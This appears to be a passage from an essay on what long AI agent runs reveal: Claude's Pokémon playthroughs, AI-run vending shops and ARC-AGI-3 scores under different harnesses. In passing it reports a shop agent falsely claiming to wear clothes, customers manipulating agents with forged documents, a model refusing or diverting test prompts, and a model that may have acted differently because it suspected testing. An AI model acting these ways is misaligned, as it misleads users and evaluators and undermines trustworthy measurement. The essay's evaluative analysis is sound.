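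A person gets through Silph Co. in a small fraction of those 26 hours, so length isn't the main explanation. Programming suits a language model because nearly everything relevant is text. A faulty program usually produces an error message, and an agent that has forgotten yesterday's work can reread it in the files. In Silph Co., the key was a small item on the floor, and the game displayed no message when Claude walked past it. The only record of the search was Claude's own notes, which it wrote on the assumption that items on the floor were worthless.

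One programmer who followed the stream said that Opus 4.5 could write a thousand lines of good code in a day if a person reviewed the work and made small corrections. He thought the model did best when a project's knowledge was in text files. This fits the episode and suggests that Opus 4.5 would also have struggled with a programming job if the crucial fact appeared only in a picture and nobody reviewed its notes.

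### What an open run can expose

Most benchmark scores record whether the agent finished. They don't distinguish an agent that would have recovered an hour later from one that never would have. Opus 4.5 circled Erika's gym for 8,000 steps, gave up, did something else and later found the tree it needed to cut almost at once. A test with a 5,000-step limit would have given it a zero, the same score as a model that never found it.

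A long run also tests whether an agent keeps its beliefs accurate. Unlike a model taking an exam, which is given the facts, an agent that has been running for weeks gets many of its facts from its own notes. The damage from the nonexistent contact list in the AI Village occurred over four days, so a twenty-minute task would have revealed almost none of it.

Benchmarks usually set the goal as well. In an open run the agent has to keep deciding what to do next, and some of the strangest failures were decisions of this kind, such as o3's week-long search for a spreadsheet and Mona's decision to stop ordering food. Pokémon viewers noticed a milder version in Opus 4.5, which almost never pursued two aims at once, even when doing so would have helped it finish the game.

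Resistance to pressure is the hardest of these to measure with a fixed test, because people change their approach when it fails. For example, after the new manager of the Wall Street Journal's vending machine ended the free promotion, Katherine Long returned with forged documents.

Researchers can measure these failures once they know what to look for, as Duan and colleagues did with recovery. The open runs are more useful for finding new kinds of failure than for showing how common they are. Before Claudius claimed to be wearing a blazer and tie, a test designer would have had little reason to check whether a shopkeeping agent would say it was wearing clothes.

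### Reasons to distrust the runs

Most models completed or failed these tasks only once. At the usual 95% level, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, so we can infer very little from Opus 4.7's win about how often it would win again. One long run does provide a lot of evidence about how a model recovers, because it contains dozens of obstacles and hundreds of mistakes. But the obstacles aren't independent, since a bad note can affect several of them.

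Nobody has run a proper comparison, partly because it would be expensive. According to a follower of the streams, another reason is that the developers behind the Claude, Gemini and GPT runs each had free use of only one company's models.

Hershey's changes to the Claude harness make it harder to tell whether an improvement came from the model, although the partial list of changes he published helps. Details within a run can also separate the model's contribution from the harness's. For example, Opus 4.7 saw the Victory Road switches without using its new zoom tool.

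Human help is harder to rule out, because viewers of a stream see the game but may not see a developer edit the prompt. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes how Jev, a system that isn't a language model and picks its moves from a list of choices, won in under a week. Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck. Without that detail, readers would have given Jev credit for much of the coach's work. The help came from another model, but a developer's tips would distort the result in the same way. The obvious remedy is a public, timestamped log of every intervention. The AI Village comes closest to this, and the shops are furthest from it.

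Walkthroughs in the training data are a more serious problem for Pokémon than for the shops. Gemini got out of Cerulean City in 2025 partly because it had memorised that the exit was behind a tree on the east side. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze reports that Claude Fable 5 mentioned an item called Oak's Parcel in its notes 141 turns before the game showed it, and attributes half of the model's fluency in FireRed to memorised walkthroughs. That share is a guess, but the early note is hard to explain without memorisation.

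Karten and colleagues argue that knowing facts about Pokémon is different from using them over thousands of decisions with part of the game hidden. The streams partly support this. Claude knew that it needed the move Cut to enter Erika's gym, but it tried to cut through the roof. Because contamination gives the model part of the answer in advance, its failures are more informative, though its wins are less impressive.

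A cleaner test would change the game and keep everything else the same. qingze ran Fable 5 on the same harness for 2,000 turns of *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game whose map the model could not recite. This removes only some of the contamination, because the game keeps many of the usual Pokémon rules. A better example may be *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that came out after the training data for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites a recording by the academic Ethan Mollick in which the model wins one of the game's randomised daily challenges. This is a single win that OpenAI chose to mention, but the training data could not have included a walkthrough for it.

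Selective publication is the last problem, and it affects benchmarks too. Anthropic released less than a minute of Fable 5's FireRed run. Outside testers also had trouble checking the model's other results. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8, and that some evaluators held back their private questions because Anthropic would store them for 30 days.

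The best reply is that a company can hardly hide its failures on a live stream, and Anthropic's stream showed more than a year of them. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has since finished FireRed on a public stream with a vision-only harness. This makes Anthropic's claim more believable but doesn't supply the missing details of Anthropic's run.

### How well would a person do?

About two weeks into the first stream, a critic wrote that Claude was playing "worse than a 6-year-old". Some readers thought the critic was overestimating six-year-olds. One said that at eight or nine he had failed to leave the first room of Pokémon Red, as Claude 3 Sonnet had. He eventually got past most obstacles, but he said that, unlike Claude, he could get his mother to help.

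Another reader, who tests games before release, pointed out that games feel intuitive to people because studios work hard to remove the places where players get stuck. Adults who rarely play games often can't finish a tutorial. So a game's designers have already adjusted the test to human players, and an AI would presumably find some other game easier.

On the other side, one reader had played as a child without knowing English, working out the menus by pressing buttons at random. That reader was still confident of having needed fewer actions than Claude. The critics have the stronger case on this narrower point. Children get stuck, but few would search the same solid wall for days, if only because they would get bored and go elsewhere.

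The 26-hour average is less reliable than it looks because it comes from a website where people submit their own completion times. It leaves out everyone who gave up and probably overrepresents keen players. One reader doubted that even half of the people who play a Pokémon game finish it. Opus 4.7 took 325 hours, which is 12.5 times the average. If a typical person who persisted needed 60 hours (an invented figure), the gap would still be large, at about five times.

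Even with good measurements, how capable an agent seems depends on which people it is compared with. On the opening of Pokémon Emerald, the winning agent in Karten and colleagues' competition was about twice as fast as average players, but less than half as fast as the best human speedrunner, who took 18 minutes. One reader argued that the fair comparison is with people who play games, since nobody compares a model's programming with that of a random member of the public. Another suggested comparing the agent with someone who had read everything on the internet about the game, which would be fairer still but impractical.

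### What people predicted in 2025

The critic who compared Claude with a six-year-old thought its main weakness was executive function, meaning the ability to plan, keep track of a goal and drop a bad idea. Claude played badly even though it already had plenty of time to reason, as well as notes and tools. He therefore felt that reaching human-level AI within two years would require a new paradigm.

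Finishing Pokémon did not require a new kind of system. Opus 4.7 was the same general kind of system as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no memory beyond its context window and its notes, and it finished the game after a series of modest improvements. This doesn't settle the critic's claim, which was about human-level AI, but it greatly weakens his best evidence.

Others thought the trouble was mainly vision and memory. Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, said in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that a language model's first difficulty is understanding what it sees: "What do these pixels mean?" Vision did hold Claude back, most clearly in Victory Road. But Opus 4.6 avoided most of its predecessor's worst delays even though it could not yet reliably identify the switches there. The prediction about memory has held up better, but neither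 vision nor memory explains why Claude was so slow to test its beliefs.

A third group said that a better harness would be enough even with existing models, and that Anthropic was deliberately limiting the help it gave. Gemini's win within two months proved them right about Pokémon. Late in 2025, GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal with a fairly simple harness that included a map, taking 108 hours, roughly three times as long as a human player. By about March 2026, a Gemini model had finished Blue without the ready-made map or helpers, according to notes on the stream, although it could still write its own route-finding programs. Harnesses were enough to win the game early, and stronger models later needed less help from them. Harnesses worked less well in the shops, where rules about pricing didn't stop customers from talking the agent into giving things away.

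A few readers made the prediction that looks best in hindsight, though it got less attention. They argued that companies had barely begun to spend money on reinforcement learning, and that tasks a model does badly but not hopelessly are ideal for it. Newer models recover from mistakes more often, as such training should make them do, but the companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to confirm the cause.

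One of these optimists predicted in March 2025 that a model would finish Pokémon Red in under three months. Gemini finished the nearly identical Blue in May, so he was right if any model with any harness counts. If the prediction was about Claude, it was off by about a year, because Claude did not finish on its own stream until May 2026. Another reader made the safer prediction that a company would eventually win with a carefully built harness, that many people would be impressed, and that he would point out that the training data was full of advice on the game.

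On Metaculus, a forecasting website, people predicted when Claude would finish the game. One participant remembered the 2025 forecast as clearly overestimating Claude's speed, and partly blamed the encouraging updates he had been posting. The 2026 forecast was much more accurate. From February, forecasters mostly expected a win in May or June, and Claude won in May. This question was easier because they had a year of results to work from and Opus 4.6 had reached the last cave quickly, but they still had to guess when a model that could see the switches would replace the stuck one.

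### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, seems to address many of these problems. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and win in as few actions as it can. ARC Prize holds back some of the games, so the model can't rely on a remembered walkthrough for those, and the score compares the model's actions with those of people. The model also receives the games as text, so poor vision can't explain its failures.

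At first, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 7.8%, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's staff examined the attempts and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness kept a record of past moves and brief notes, but dropped the oldest part once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at every move, so poor vision can't have been the only reason that models struggled with games.

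OpenAI then changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and compacted old history instead of dropping it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI wanted a better score, but ARC Prize found an even larger difference in its own tests of the next model.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on two harnesses, published on the same day in September 2026. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses OpenAI's compaction.

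| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter but a large difference with the Standard harness, where a little reasoning was worse than none. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness by 34 points. If "none" really switches off the hidden reasoning, there was little reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain there must have come from how the harness kept the history. Extra reasoning seems to have partly made up for poor memory, at greater cost than fixing the memory.

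Many news reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. This overstated the improvement because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times as high.

ARC Prize used a plain harness because it wanted the same conditions for every company's models, and it thinks a future human-level AI should be able to cope with those conditions. OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and that customers use them that way. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. The Provider Adapter is also a much less suspicious form of help than Gemini's boulder helper in Pokémon, since it stores what the model has worked out and adds no information about the game.

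It does make companies harder to compare, because each may use a different adapter. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet of ARC Prize called this "a potential parity issue" but said he could accept it if everyone reported the settings and the cost. The article's headline shows why that reporting is needed, because it compares scores from different setups. Opus 5 had set the official record of 30.2% a few days earlier, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), while Sol's 38.3% came from OpenAI's harness and the public games.

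The choice of harness can change which model is ahead. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the Standard harness and 97.7% with a provider harness in November 2026. It beat Astra by 16 points on the Standard harness but lost narrowly when both used provider harnesses. Fable 5.2 also depends less on the harness. Its two scores differ by about 19 points, while Astra's differ by 36 at maximum effort. If later models continue this trend, the dispute over harnesses will matter less on these games, as it did on Pokémon.

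Scores also vary widely among other harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three from May 2026 that scored 5.2%, 38.1% and 63.1% on the public games. ARC Prize entered the lowest score itself. Outside developers reported the other two and could study the public games in advance, so those scores should be read with some caution.

The human baseline also resembles the one for Pokémon in that it excludes people who gave up. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, a much better method than collecting self-submitted times from a website, and people could solve every game. But the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games. This makes Astra's result more impressive, because with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort it used fewer actions than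 the median successful player on 96% of levels. However, the testers earned $5 for each game they completed, which gave them no incentive to save actions.

A model can't memorise hidden games, but a company can still prepare it by training it on thousands of similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls it plausible that Anthropic gave Opus 5 targeted training for this kind of puzzle, though the company hasn't explained the model's sudden gain. Whether such training counts as cheating depends on how well the skill carries over to other work.

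The livestreams could copy one practice from ARC-AGI-3. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains how ARC Prize's staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, then had programming agents compare every recorded attempt with it to find where the model's reasoning went wrong. Correct strategies for Pokémon Red already exist, so anyone with the stream's full logs could replace many of the arguments about bottlenecks with counts of how often Claude failed to see an object, forgot a fact or didn't test a belief.

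ARC-AGI-3 can't replace the shops as a test of AI agents. Its games have fixed rules and a definite end, with no one forging documents or asking for discounts, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they lack the complexity of the real world. Fable 5.2 has the best Standard score reported so far and evidently learns unfamiliar puzzles faster than most people, yet it came only twelfth at running a simulated vending business for a year. Andon Labs found that it paid 40% more for its goods and struggled with memory, although its suspicion that it was being tested may explain part of the result.
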